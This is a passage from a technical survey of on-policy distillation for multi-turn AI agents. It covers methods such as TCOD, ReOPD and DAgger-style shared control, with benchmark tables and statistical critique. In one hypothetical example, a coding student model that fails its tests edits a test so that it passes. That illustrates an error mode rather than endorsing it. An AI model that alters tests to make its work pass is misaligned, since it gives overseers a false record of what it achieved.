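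RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026) concludes that technical measures, such as raising the cost of distillation or degrading the resulting models, are unlikely by themselves to change the incentives that make distillation attractive, and that governments might need broader policy tools. Just Security makes a similar argument about private defenses and favors American sanctions against the laboratories responsible.

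The Qwen3 figures make RAND's position plausible. On-policy distillation produced a better model than reinforcement learning, and would have used fewer GPU hours even if it had needed nine times as many as it did. But those hours come from a company using its own teacher, so they don't show what it would cost to copy someone else's. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a frontier model has demonstrated an ability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

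Access controls also have gaps. According to Tom's Hardware, foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Buyers can use these logs for cloning without ever contacting the teacher, but the logs don't include feedback on the buyer's own student. Controls on live access could therefore make on-policy training from a closed teacher harder without stopping cloning, and they wouldn't restrict the use of open-weight teachers.

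Because distillation has many legitimate uses, some analysts want narrower measures. War on the Rocks proposes sanctions for industrial-scale fraud rather than for distillation itself. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the US Senate, recommends measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models. These measures would be worth having even if, as RAND expects, they fail to deter distillation.

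## Why on-policy distillation becomes unstable over many turns

On-policy distillation works only if the teacher's probabilities are reliable in the states the student reaches. Over many turns, a student's early mistakes change the environment as well as the transcript, and the teacher must score situations it would rarely reach itself. Some students trained this way got steadily worse until they completed almost no tasks.

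### The coding agent without a reliable guide

Suppose the coding student trains alone on the empty-date bug, with a limit of 80 turns. On turn three it edits the wrong function. The tests fail, so on turn five it changes a test so that the test passes, and on turn nine it edits a second file to work around its first edit. By turn 20 the project contains three bad changes, the test log is misleading, and the transcript contains an argument for each change.

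The teacher's scores are useful on turn three, where the teacher gives the wrong edit a low probability. They may not be useful by turn 20, because the teacher would have submitted its patch on turn seven and was probably trained on few transcripts like this one. Its probabilities may be spread over many commands, so almost everything the student writes gets a low score, including a sensible command to undo all the edits. Or, if the student has run the same failing command five times, the teacher may give a sixth attempt a high probability, so the KL divergence is small.

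Training only on the teacher's prefixes would keep the scores reliable but bring back the original weakness of behavior cloning.

### Rising divergence and falling success

*TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this failure in ALFWorld, where an agent has up to 30 turns to complete a household chore through text commands. It ran ordinary on-policy distillation on students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The two teachers were a general Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion, already trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning.

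In students with fewer than 3 billion parameters, the divergence from the teacher rose during training, responses grew longer, and the success rate fell to almost zero. Larger students learned, but their divergence started at about 1,000 and ended at about 60, so early training was unstable for them too.

Within a rollout, the divergence increased from turn to turn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the student could be imitating the teacher less well on later turns, or that the teacher could be uncertain in the unfamiliar states the student has reached. In either case, they attribute the increase to accumulated errors.

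### A curriculum over trajectory length

Their remedy, TCOD (Temporal Curriculum On-Policy Distillation), limits how many turns the student controls and raises the limit as training proceeds. At update $n$ the limit is

$$k = k_{\text{start}} + \lfloor n/\eta \rfloor$$

where $\eta$ is the number of updates before the student gets another turn. The main experiments start with one turn and use $\eta = 2$, so the student reaches the full 30 turns after 58 of the 250 updates.

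In the forward version, the student always starts at the beginning of the task, and the rollout stops after $k$ turns. The coding student would at first practice only its opening search, then the search and the choice of a file, and so on. In the backward version, the program replays a successful teacher run up to the last $k$ turns, and the student finishes it. The coding student would at first only submit a finished patch, then run the tests and submit it, and eventually do the whole task.

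The table gives success rates in ALFWorld with the specialized 7-billion-parameter teacher. "New rooms" are layouts and combinations of objects that didn't appear in training.

| Training | 3B student, familiar rooms | 3B student, new rooms | 7B student, familiar rooms | 7B student, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 32.1% | 25.4% | 54.3% | 48.7% |
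| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 65.7% | 60.5% | 75.4% | 72.1% |
| TCOD, forward | 81.4% | 79.2% | 82.1% | 76.1% |
| TCOD, backward | 77.9% | 70.9% | 86.4% | 77.6% |
| Teacher | 85.7% | 76.9% | 85.7% | 76.9% |

With the general 30-billion-parameter teacher, TCOD's curriculum mainly prevented collapse. The researchers also tested students with this teacher on WebShop, an online-shopping task of up to 15 turns, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments lasting up to 30 turns each. Across the three environments, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged a 0.2% success rate with ordinary distillation and between 18.2% and 18.8% with TCOD, compared with 30.3% for the teacher. A 4-billion-parameter student didn't collapse under ordinary distillation, and TCOD raised its average from 27.6% to at most 29.5%.

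TCOD also reduced training time by nearly 32% because its early rollouts are short. Unlike the forward version, the backward version needs a collection of successful teacher runs.

Wang and colleagues claim that their students can exceed the teacher's abilities. On 121 ALFWorld tasks that the teacher had failed in ten attempts, the teacher solved 6.6% when tested again, while the 7-billion-parameter student trained with the backward version solved 20.7%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because choosing tasks the teacher had failed guarantees the teacher a low score, the tasks came from the training set, and ordinary distillation already reached 13.2%.

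The tests also differ from coding in an important way, because the evaluation prompt included only the agent's two most recent steps, whereas a coding agent usually sees its whole transcript. An old mistake could therefore affect the ALFWorld agent mostly through the state of the household, and much less through the agent's own earlier text.

### The two-sided shift

*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of training prefixes as a *two-sided shift*. Prefixes closer to the student's own are more relevant to what the student will face, while the teacher's advice is more reliable on prefixes closer to the teacher's.

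Ideally, training would use the student's own prefixes and the best possible advice at each one. Actual training uses prefixes from some distribution $\rho_t$ at turn $t$, with the teacher's probabilities as the advice. Liao and colleagues prove that the ideal loss and the actual loss differ by at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big\{\,2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_S^t,\rho_t) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho_t}\big[\epsilon_T(h)\big]\Big\}$$

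averaged over tasks. Here $d_S^t$ is the distribution of the student's own prefixes at turn $t$, and $B$ is the largest possible loss against the ideal advice. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The last term, $\epsilon_T(h)$, is the change in the loss at prefix $h$ when the teacher's advice replaces the ideal advice.

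The proof makes the two changes one at a time. Replacing the student's prefixes while keeping the ideal advice changes the loss by at most the first term. Then replacing the advice while keeping the new prefixes changes it by at most the second term.

Fully on-policy training makes the first term zero, but the second can grow as the student's mistakes take the teacher further from familiar states. Training on the teacher's own prefixes should keep the second term small, but the first grows with depth because the student becomes less likely to have followed the same path.

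Liao and colleagues conclude that training should balance the two, but the bound alone doesn't establish this. Suppose the loss against the teacher can't exceed $B$ either. Moving 10% of the training away from the student's prefixes then lowers the second term by at most $0.1B$ and raises the first by $0.2B$, so the bound is always lowest for fully on-policy training. Because the bound is only an upper limit on the error, a compromise may still work better in practice, but experiments would have to show that.

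### Replaying the teacher's prefixes

Liao and colleagues propose ReOPD, which trains the student on stored teacher runs. It cuts a run off before some turn $t$ and gives the student everything up to that point, including the teacher's commands and the environment's replies. The student writes the next turn, and the teacher scores the student's tokens in the usual way. ReOPD then discards the student's command without executing it.

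For example, if the coding student edits the wrong function after the teacher's first two turns, it gets a low score for the edit. But the edit is never executed, so the student can't practice undoing it on turn four. The student's own choices shape the prefix only within the current turn, and each turn starts from a state the teacher reached, as in behavior cloning.

ReOPD also trains more on early turns, because each further turn makes it less likely that the student would have followed the teacher's path. It samples turn $t$ with probability proportional to $\kappa^t$, and the main experiments use $\kappa = 0.6$. In a run with many turns, the first five receive about 92% of the training, and everything after turn ten receives 0.6%.

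Liao and colleagues trained students with ReOPD and with ordinary on-policy distillation in a live environment, for 200 updates each. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of math problems, where the models could run Python code up to 16 times per problem. All teachers and students are Qwen3 models. After an initial round of fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 45.0% and the 8-billion-parameter student 46.8%.

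| Teacher | Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student after ordinary distillation | Student after ReOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 55.5% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| 8B | 4B | 49.9% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| 30B | 4B | 62.7% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| 30B | 8B | 62.7% | 56.5% | 56.8% |

The two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other on questions that required up to four web-style searches. They were equally close when one student trained on math and search together.

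The researchers attribute ReOPD's math gains to a large gap between teacher and student, which would make the teacher unreliable on the student's prefixes. The accuracy results don't support this explanation. The 4-billion-parameter student gained most with the 8-billion-parameter teacher, which was initially only 4.9 points ahead, and least with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, which was 17.7 points ahead. However, the researchers define the gap by the models' probabilities, which need not follow accuracy.

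Another of their experiments better supports the idea of teacher reliability. They kept the same 8-billion-parameter teacher for scoring but took the prefixes from larger or stronger models. Students trained with these prefixes did worse than students trained with the teacher's own, even though the stronger models presumably made fewer mistakes.

ReOPD made no tool calls during student training and was at least four times as fast per rollout. Ordinary distillation needed up to 32 parallel processes for tool calls, and the search environment occupied 80 GB of GPU memory. The stored runs already existed from the teacher's own reinforcement learning, but a developer without such runs would have to generate them.

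### Choosing which turns to train on

*TurnOPD* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that divergence fell on later turns in ALFWorld, which seems to contradict *TCOD*. The difference may come partly from how the two studies measured divergence. *TurnOPD* averaged it over tokens, while the initial values near 1,000 in *TCOD* suggest a sum over many tokens, which rises when responses get longer. The two studies also used different models.

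Low divergence on late turns doesn't show that the student has learned to handle them. In ALFWorld, failed rollouts mostly had lower divergence than successful ones, especially on later turns. The researchers attribute this to failing agents getting stuck in loops, after which both student and teacher predict more of the same. If the text so far determines 90% of the next token's probability identically for both models, the measured divergence is at most a tenth of the divergence between how they distribute the remaining 10%.

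TurnOPD stops rollouts at a depth that covers at least 80% of successful runs, which it estimates from occasional full-length attempts. It also gradually shifts the loss toward weighting each turn equally. Under the usual weighting by token, the deepest third of the measured turns in ALFWorld accounted for only about 4% of the loss. A 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 86.3% after 1.9 hours of training with TurnOPD, compared with 83.0% after 4.4 hours of ordinary distillation.

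*Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds some of the student's mistakes to prefix replay. In about 10% of the stored runs, a frozen copy of the student takes the first few turns and the teacher finishes the task. The method, CARE-OPD, keeps only successful runs. The teacher then reviews each run and selects 40% of its own turns, favoring diagnoses, corrections and checks that later results supported. During training, the current student writes its own version of a selected turn, and CARE-OPD ignores the responses on which the teacher is least confident.

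One of these runs might contain the coding student's wrong edit on turn three and the teacher's decision to undo it on turn four. The new student can then practice that correction, which ReOPD's stored runs would not include. On SWE-bench Verified, CARE-OPD raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student from 53.2% to 59.5%. The 27-billion-parameter teacher scored 67.2%.

### A teacher with information the student lacks

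A different problem can appear even on the first turn. Some developers give the teacher *privileged information* during training, such as the correct answer or supporting documents, to get better feedback. The teacher may be the same model as the student, with this information added to its context.

If the coding teacher is given the finished patch, it can identify the file with the bug without searching. It would then rate opening that file immediately as the best first move and the student's search for "date" as unnecessary. The student doesn't have the patch, so it needs the search to find the bug. Training on the teacher's scores would teach the student to guess which file to open instead of searching.

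*Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 698 searches by an agent answering HotpotQA questions, many of which require facts from more than one page. A 3-billion-parameter model scored each search query twice, with and without a relevant fact in its context. To see whether a search helped, the researchers let the student continue from the real results and from results with the supporting passages masked, then compared its answers.

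The search had helped in 396 cases. Giving the teacher the fact lowered its score for the search in 251 of them (63%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 70%). If the fact had made no systematic difference, we would expect about half of the scores to fall, so the bias is clear but far from universal.

Their repair, ISA-Distill, first estimates whether the student already knows the fact. The student answers a short question about it 32 times without searching, and the program converts its average confidence into a number $k$ between 0 and 1. The teacher then scores the student's action under two conditions. In one it has the fact and an instruction to use it, which gives a score $z^K$. In the other it has only the question and an instruction to look for evidence, which gives $z^S$. The combined feedback is

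$$k\,z^K + (1-k)\,z^S$$

so a student that probably doesn't know the fact gets more credit for searching. This feedback adjusts the size of an ordinary reward for correct answers but can't reverse its sign. A student that is confidently wrong could still get too little encouragement to search.

A 3-billion-parameter student trained with ISA-Distill answered 43.9% of questions correctly, averaged over seven question sets, and made 2.22 searches per question. Using only the evidence-seeking score, which always encourages searching, gave 43.3% and 2.97 searches, almost the limit of three. Using only the score from the teacher with the fact gave 41.2% and 1.92 searches. Compared with the evidence-seeking score alone, ISA-Distill therefore mainly reduced the number of searches and improved accuracy only slightly.

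In one example, the student had to find out where the singer Donna Summer died, and its first search returned only the location of her funeral. The student trained with ISA-Distill searched again and found the answer. A student trained with an earlier method, EviSD, answered without evidence that she had died in a Miami hospital.

Privileged information can do much more damage when training has no reward for correct answers. In *Beyond Timestamps*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained each student only on scores from a copy of itself that had extra guidance about the task. Accuracy on search questions fell from 31.7% to 0.0% for the 3-billion-parameter student and from 33.9% to 6.2% for the 7-billion-parameter student. Adding rewards for correct answers raised search accuracy to 43.9% and 47.0%, respectively. In ALFWorld, both students improved even without those rewards. The experiment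 doesn't isolate the cause of the collapse in search accuracy, so a bias against searching is only one possible explanation.

Even without the privileged information, the teacher would score searches imperfectly. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) points out that the per-token score ignores what a search returns, so a query gets the same score whether it finds the missing fact or nothing useful.

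### Tests by other teams and at equal cost

TCOD and ReOPD both did worse in tests by the developers of rival methods than in the papers that introduced them. Zhou and colleagues compared the forward version of TCOD with ordinary distillation after 100 updates, and again at equal training time, set by the fastest method on each task.

| Task and student | Ordinary, equal time | TCOD, equal time | Ordinary, equal updates | TCOD, equal updates |
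|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7B | 73.5% | 80.1% | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 90.8% | 86.5% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| Multi-step search, 2B | 45.8% | 45.6% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| WebShop, 1.7B | 77.0% | 80.5% | 81.7% | 81.7% |

TCOD helped in two of the four comparisons at equal time and in none at equal updates. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the backward version.

Ordinary distillation also worked here for a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had solved no ALFWorld tasks before training, while a student of the same size in *TCOD* collapsed to 0.3%. The newer test used an 8-billion-parameter teacher specialized in ALFWorld, and *TCOD* used a general 30-billion-parameter teacher for that student. This may explain the difference, although a 1.5-billion-parameter student in *TCOD* also collapsed with a specialized teacher. A small student and a long task don't always lead to collapse, and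 nobody seems to have established which other conditions matter.

ReOPD matched ordinary on-policy distillation on tasks with at most 16 tool calls, but it fell behind when Hou and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified, where runs averaged 85 turns. It scored 53.9% with $\kappa = 0.9$, the best value they tried. Ordinary distillation scored 56.3%, or 57.7% when it trained on one random turn per rollout, and fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs scored 54.7%. The first term of the two-sided shift plausibly explains this, since the teacher's prefixes become less like the student's as runs get longer.

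The same study has the most complete timing comparison, because it uses identical hardware and includes the time spent collecting stored runs. Prefix replay without ReOPD's preference for early turns took 2.9 hours in total. Ordinary distillation took 7.5 hours when each update waited for all rollouts to finish and 5.5 hours when it didn't. Prefix replay was therefore 1.9 to 2.6 times as fast, a smaller gain than the fourfold speedup per rollout that Liao and colleagues reported.

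CARE-OPD took 3.0 hours and scored 2.4 points more than the 5.5-hour version of ordinary distillation, which is about 12 more of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds, and the gap is much larger than the variation between seeds. No other team seems to have tested CARE-OPD or TurnOPD yet, or to have compared all four repairs with the same teacher and student.

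## Letting the teacher take over partway through a task

Replaying a teacher's runs keeps the teacher's scores reliable but gives the student little practice with its own mistakes. Other methods let the student make a mistake and then have the teacher take over. Suppose the coding student edits the wrong function on turn three and keeps working on it until turn six. The teacher takes over on turn seven, undoes the edit, finds the right function and submits a patch that passes the tests. The rollout then contains a complete recovery from a mistake the teacher would not have made.

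### The student starts and the teacher finishes

Lauffer and colleagues call such runs *on-policy expert corrections*. In each run, a program switches from the student to the teacher at a randomly chosen turn between 0 and 30. It rewrites the transcript in the teacher's format, because the two models use different system prompts and tool calls, but it doesn't indicate that another model wrote the earlier turns. If the student submits a patch before the switch, the program discards the run.

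Only runs whose final patch passes the unit tests enter the training set. A second filter removes runs with the same command three times in a row, or with 20 or more file-reading commands in a row. Some of these runs pass the tests because the task is easy enough to solve despite a long loop. The student then trains on the teacher's turns in the remaining runs, while its own turns stay in the context but don't count toward the loss.

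In the main experiment, the teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had trained on 2,000 of Claude's runs. When Claude took over partway through, 62.3% of the runs passed the tests, compared with 36% when the student worked alone. Claude had solved every task at least once before, so some of the remaining failures may come from damage the student did before the switch.

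| Further training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full teacher runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections, without the repetition filter | 36.4% |
| Corrections, with the student's turns counted in the loss | 31.8% |

A student trained on a mixture of 961 corrections and 961 full runs solved 23 more tasks than one trained on 2,000 full teacher runs, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on runs it had completed alone made it much worse, even though all of those runs had passed the tests. This kind of training made little difference to a 7-billion-parameter student.

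The best score, 40.0%, is no higher than the 40.2% that *SWE-smith* reported for cloning alone with about the same number of runs. But that model scored only 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it in their own setup. The evidence for corrections therefore comes from comparisons within one setup, where the gain over cloning is 4 to 5 points. On 500 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so the gain could be partly luck. The 8-point loss from training on the student's turns is harder to explain as luck.

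Lauffer and colleagues also conclude that later switches help more, but the differences they measured are well within the noise. Students trained on sets with switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 scored 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, all close to the 31.2% from before this training.

The corrections didn't clearly keep the student from getting stuck in loops, either. GPT-5 classified the failed runs by cause. Among those that ended without a patch, it attributed 50.0% to loops after cloning and 53.7% after the best mixture. The repetition filter may be part of the reason, since it also discards runs in which the teacher breaks the student out of a loop.

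### Drawing control at every turn

Li and colleagues use a method closer to DAgger. The teacher controls each turn with probability $\beta$, and its command is the training label even when the student is in control.

In the earlier DAgger example, $\beta$ was 0, so the student's own command ran on turn four even though the teacher advised undoing the wrong edit. If the teacher has control on turn four instead, the program executes the undo and the run continues from a repaired project. With on-policy expert corrections, the student would get no label for the wrong edit, because training ignores the turns before the switch.

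In a second version, which the researchers call AggreVaTe-style, the student controls a random number of turns, up to 40, and the teacher finishes the task. Longer student stretches become more likely as training proceeds. The teacher still labels every turn, including the student's. Only the handover from student to teacher comes from AggreVaTe. The original algorithm learns from the measured outcome of each trial action, whereas in this version the student learns to copy the teacher's commands.

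The teacher was Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, and the students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. Training ran for five rounds, each with 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests. After each round, the student trained only on that round's labels, whereas DAgger retrains on the labels from all rounds so far. The researchers kept every run that ended in a valid patch, whether or not the patch passed the tests.

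They evaluated the students on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 34 didn't build in their setup.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Some of these comparisons are less fair than others because the students' training data differed. The reinforcement-learning students trained on a different set of only 293 tasks. The cloned students trained on 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, while the DAgger-style students could draw on up to 2,560 runs, so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect the amount of data.

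On-policy distillation is the closest match to shared control because it used the same number of attempts and the same training settings, but the filter for valid patches could still have favored shared control. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter student submitted a patch on only 52% of the SWE-bench tasks. If it did about as badly on the training tasks, the filter would have discarded nearly half of the first-round runs for on-policy distillation, and far fewer of the runs in which the teacher controlled most turns.

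The researchers also compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples, testing the students on 100 of the SWE-bench tasks. With about 3,000 samples, the DAgger-style 4-billion-parameter student solved 20% and the one trained by on-policy distillation solved 13%. With more samples, the DAgger-style student reached 26%, while the cloned student peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. Because there were only 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4 points.

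### How solid is a gain of 3.9 points?

On 466 tasks, a score of 27.3% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.273 \times 0.727}{466}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

and the 23.4% from on-policy distillation has one of about 2.0. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2.9 points, so the gain of 3.9 is 1.4 standard errors. A gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in six even if the methods were equally good. The 3.6-point gain for the larger student is slightly weaker evidence, at 1.2 standard errors. That both students improved is encouraging, but both took the same 466 tasks.

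A paired test could be more informative, because it uses only the tasks on which the two students got different results. The DAgger-style student solved 127 tasks and the other solved 109, a difference of 18. Suppose 49 tasks were solved only by the DAgger-style student and 31 only by the other, so that their results differed on 80 tasks. The standard error of the difference would then be $\sqrt{80}$, or about 9 tasks, and the gain would be about two standard errors. If their results differed on 150 tasks, the gain would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The published totals aren't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

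Li and colleagues report one score per method, so even a paired test wouldn't show how much the result depends on the particular training run. A second run with different random choices could shift a score by a point or more. The 3.9-point gain is therefore suggestive evidence that shared control beats on-policy distillation on coding tasks.

### Divergence and failures

Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4-billion-parameter student was from its teacher in states the student reached alone. They ran the student once on each of 100 SWE-Gym tasks and averaged the reverse KL per token. The cloned student's average fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to 0.126. The average stayed near 0.10 with both shared-control methods. With on-policy distillation, it was still about 0.126 after 3,000 samples.

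The researchers attribute the cloned student's later rise to covariate shift. Overfitting could also explain it, because that student made three passes over only 684 runs, with a learning rate that started about three times as high. The curves also can't establish that one agent is better, since agents stuck in loops can have low divergence. Here, though, the cloned and DAgger-style students rank in the same order by success rate as by divergence.

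To see what had changed in the students' behavior, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 assign one main cause to each failure. The table converts their percentages for the 4-billion-parameter student into approximate numbers of tasks.

| Outcome | Cloning | On-policy distillation | AggreVaTe-style | DAgger-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 107 | 109 | 114 | 127 |
| Wrong solution | 194 | 221 | 225 | 212 |
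| Wrong file | 83 | 67 | 53 | 65 |
| Syntax or runtime error | 71 | 62 | 61 | 52 |
| No patch submitted | 11 | 7 | 13 | 10 |

The DAgger-style student submitted about 10 fewer patches with syntax or runtime errors than the student trained with on-policy distillation, and 9 fewer with a wrong solution. The AggreVaTe-style student edited the wrong file least often. Li and colleagues suggest that the teacher's longer uninterrupted stretches helped this student learn to find the right place in the code.

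Among the runs without a patch, loops account for 44.3% after on-policy distillation and 22.7% after DAgger-style training, while overflowing the context window accounts for 15.4% and 57.5%. The researchers infer that the DAgger-style student's main remaining limit is its capacity for long contexts. But these percentages describe about 7 runs and 10 runs, so the difference in loops is roughly three runs against two, which is very weak evidence that shared control prevents loops. No whole number of runs out of 7 gives 44.3%, so the researchers may have computed the shares in some other way.

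### What the teacher's turns cost

The DAgger-style method requires more work from the teacher than on-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scores the student's output. The teacher has to write a command at every turn, including the student's turns. If the 2,560 runs averaged 40 turns, the teacher wrote about 100,000 commands. Over the five rounds, the student controlled about 28% of turns, and on those turns the teacher's command was used only as a label.

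For cloning, the teacher probably wrote almost as many commands, since it attempted all 2,338 training tasks to collect the 684 successful runs. But cloning can reuse those runs for any number of students, while labels made for one student fit another less well.

The teacher in this experiment also takes unusually little compute to run, because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, fewer than either student uses. With a large commercial model as the teacher, the same 100,000 commands could become the main expense.

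Switching back and forth also requires more computation. A model normally stores its intermediate computations for the text it has already processed to avoid repeating them. In the Scale AI blog post *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer points out that a simple version of DAgger has to rebuild this store at every query, while a single handover requires building it only once. If a transcript grows by 1,000 tokens per turn for 40 turns, a teacher that starts afresh each time processes 820,000 tokens of history instead of 40,000. Software that keeps the stored computations for the part of the transcript shared between queries can avoid most of this repetition.

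A developer can also limit how long the teacher stays in control. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OLIVE, a method in which the current student plays the first 5 or 10 turns and the teacher then plays at most 5. The student trains on the teacher's turns, whether or not the run succeeds. On reasoning problems answered in a single response, OLIVE took about as many GPU hours as on-policy distillation. The researchers don't give the same comparison for agents, which also have to wait for their environments.

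They tested OLIVE on five text environments with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The tasks allowed 16 to 30 turns.

| Environment | Before training | On-policy distillation | Guided-OPD | OLIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 19.4% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 40.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| TextCraft | 23.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% | 55.3% |
| BabyAI | 38.3% | 43.1% | 67.8% | 67.5% |
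| SearchQA | 30.5% | 29.6% | 37.5% | 39.1% |

In ScienceWorld, the student almost never succeeded by itself, and on-policy distillation, which relied on the teacher's scores of these failed attempts, did not improve it. Having the teacher take five turns partway through each attempt raised the student's success rate to 7.5%, which is still low.

OLIVE and the methods of Lauffer and colleagues and Li and colleagues need only text from the teacher, so all three work with black-box teachers. With GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher in ScienceWorld, a student cloned from one stored run per task was ahead for the first two passes through the tasks and then stopped improving. OLIVE's student kept improving and finished 13% ahead after five passes. It received up to 5 teacher turns per task in each pass, or at most 25 in total. That is about the length of one full teacher run, so OLIVE's advantage probably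 doesn't come from more teacher text.

### States that are only partly the student's

Shared control gives up some of the benefit of on-policy data. If the teacher takes over on turn 16 of a 40-turn run, the student trains on 25 turns, but only the first of them has a history written entirely by the student. In the history of the last turn, the teacher wrote 24 of the 39 turns. The student sees how the teacher recovers, but not the new mistakes it would make if it attempted the same recovery itself.

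Filtering by unit tests further narrows the range of states in the training data. If the coding student deletes the only copy of a required file, the teacher will fail too, and the filter will remove the run. The only mistakes left in the data are ones the teacher could repair. Because the loss excludes the student's own turns, training on these runs doesn't directly teach it to avoid the deletion.

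In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the teacher still mostly determined which states the student saw. They set $\beta$ to 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. Even at 0.6, the student acts for less than two turns at a time on average, and it controls all of the first five turns in only 1% of runs. Yet the finished agent has to complete the whole task alone. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires the average $\beta$ to approach zero. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no such guarantee either.

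The teacher's help can instead fade out completely. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Guided-OPD, in which the teacher starts by controlling every turn. Its share falls to zero over the first 80% of training, and the rest is ordinary on-policy distillation. On three environments, with students of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, success rates averaged 25.5% higher, in relative terms, than with on-policy distillation throughout. Guided-OPD also beat on-policy distillation in all five environments in tests by the developers of OLIVE, a rival method, who had no reason to favor it.

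Choosing how much control to give the teacher is another case of the two-sided shift. But shared control has one advantage over prefix replay, because the student's mistakes actually happen and the teacher has to deal with the results.

### Choosing when to step in

A random switch can interrupt a student that is doing well or arrive long after the damage. Several newer methods therefore try to detect when the student needs help. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, let the student propose a complete turn and estimate its divergence from the teacher before executing it. For each token they compute

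$$g = r - 1 - \log r$$

where $r$ is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. If $s$ is the average of $g$ over the turn, the teacher replaces the proposal with probability $s/(1+s)$. An average of 0.25 gives a 20% chance of replacement, and an average of 4 gives 80%.

This estimate equals the reverse KL on average, but it can be misleading for a single proposal. In the earlier three-token example, the student gave "edit" a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gave it 0.01. If the whole turn were one token, the teacher would step in 73% of the time when the student wrote "edit" and 61% of the time when it wrote "undo". The teacher favors "undo", but would still step in that often because the student gave it a much lower probability than the teacher did. Song and Zheng note that disagreement can reflect a harmless alternative, and that it may not reveal an error both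 models make.

Other methods use different signals to decide when the teacher should step in. *UOPD* (2026) tested having the teacher replace a single student action at a step where the teacher had low confidence, and reports more successes and less backtracking than with a replacement at a random step or no replacement. Relay-OPD, according to *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), hands over to the teacher when the teacher would start to reflect and the student would not. *SteerDistill* (2026) looks for the first point where a failed run departs from a successful one on the same task. The teacher gives guidance at that point, and the student retries the turn until its own response passes a check. This keeps the correction in the student's own words, but the method needs a successful run for comparison.

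Developers must also decide which loss to use on tokens the teacher wrote. Guided-OPD uses forward KL on the teacher's turns and reverse KL on the student's. Liu and colleagues use reverse KL throughout, multiplying the loss on each teacher-written token by the student's probability for it divided by the teacher's. This gives the correct average loss for a given prefix, but it keeps reverse KL's weak signal on tokens the student rarely writes. If the teacher writes "undo" with probability 0.39 and the student would have written it with probability 0.0001, the weight is about 1 in 3,900. The student then learns almost nothing from the demonstration, although the takeover still moves the run into a better state.

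Liu and colleagues report that their method beat all the other distillation methods they tried, with the widest margin on long tasks. Song and Zheng point out that the weights don't correct for how the teacher's actions have already changed the histories.

### Whose history, and whose command

An agent's next token depends on the previous turns and on what the agent has already written in the current one. Each part can come from the student or the teacher. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) compared all four combinations, training the student to match the teacher's probabilities in each.

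The experiments used three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student that was given written advice on how to do the task, which the student did not receive. The table averages success rates over four benchmarks: ALFWorld, WebShop, office work, and questions that require tools.

| History | Current turn | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
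| Before training | | 17.0% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| Teacher's | Teacher's | 73.1% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
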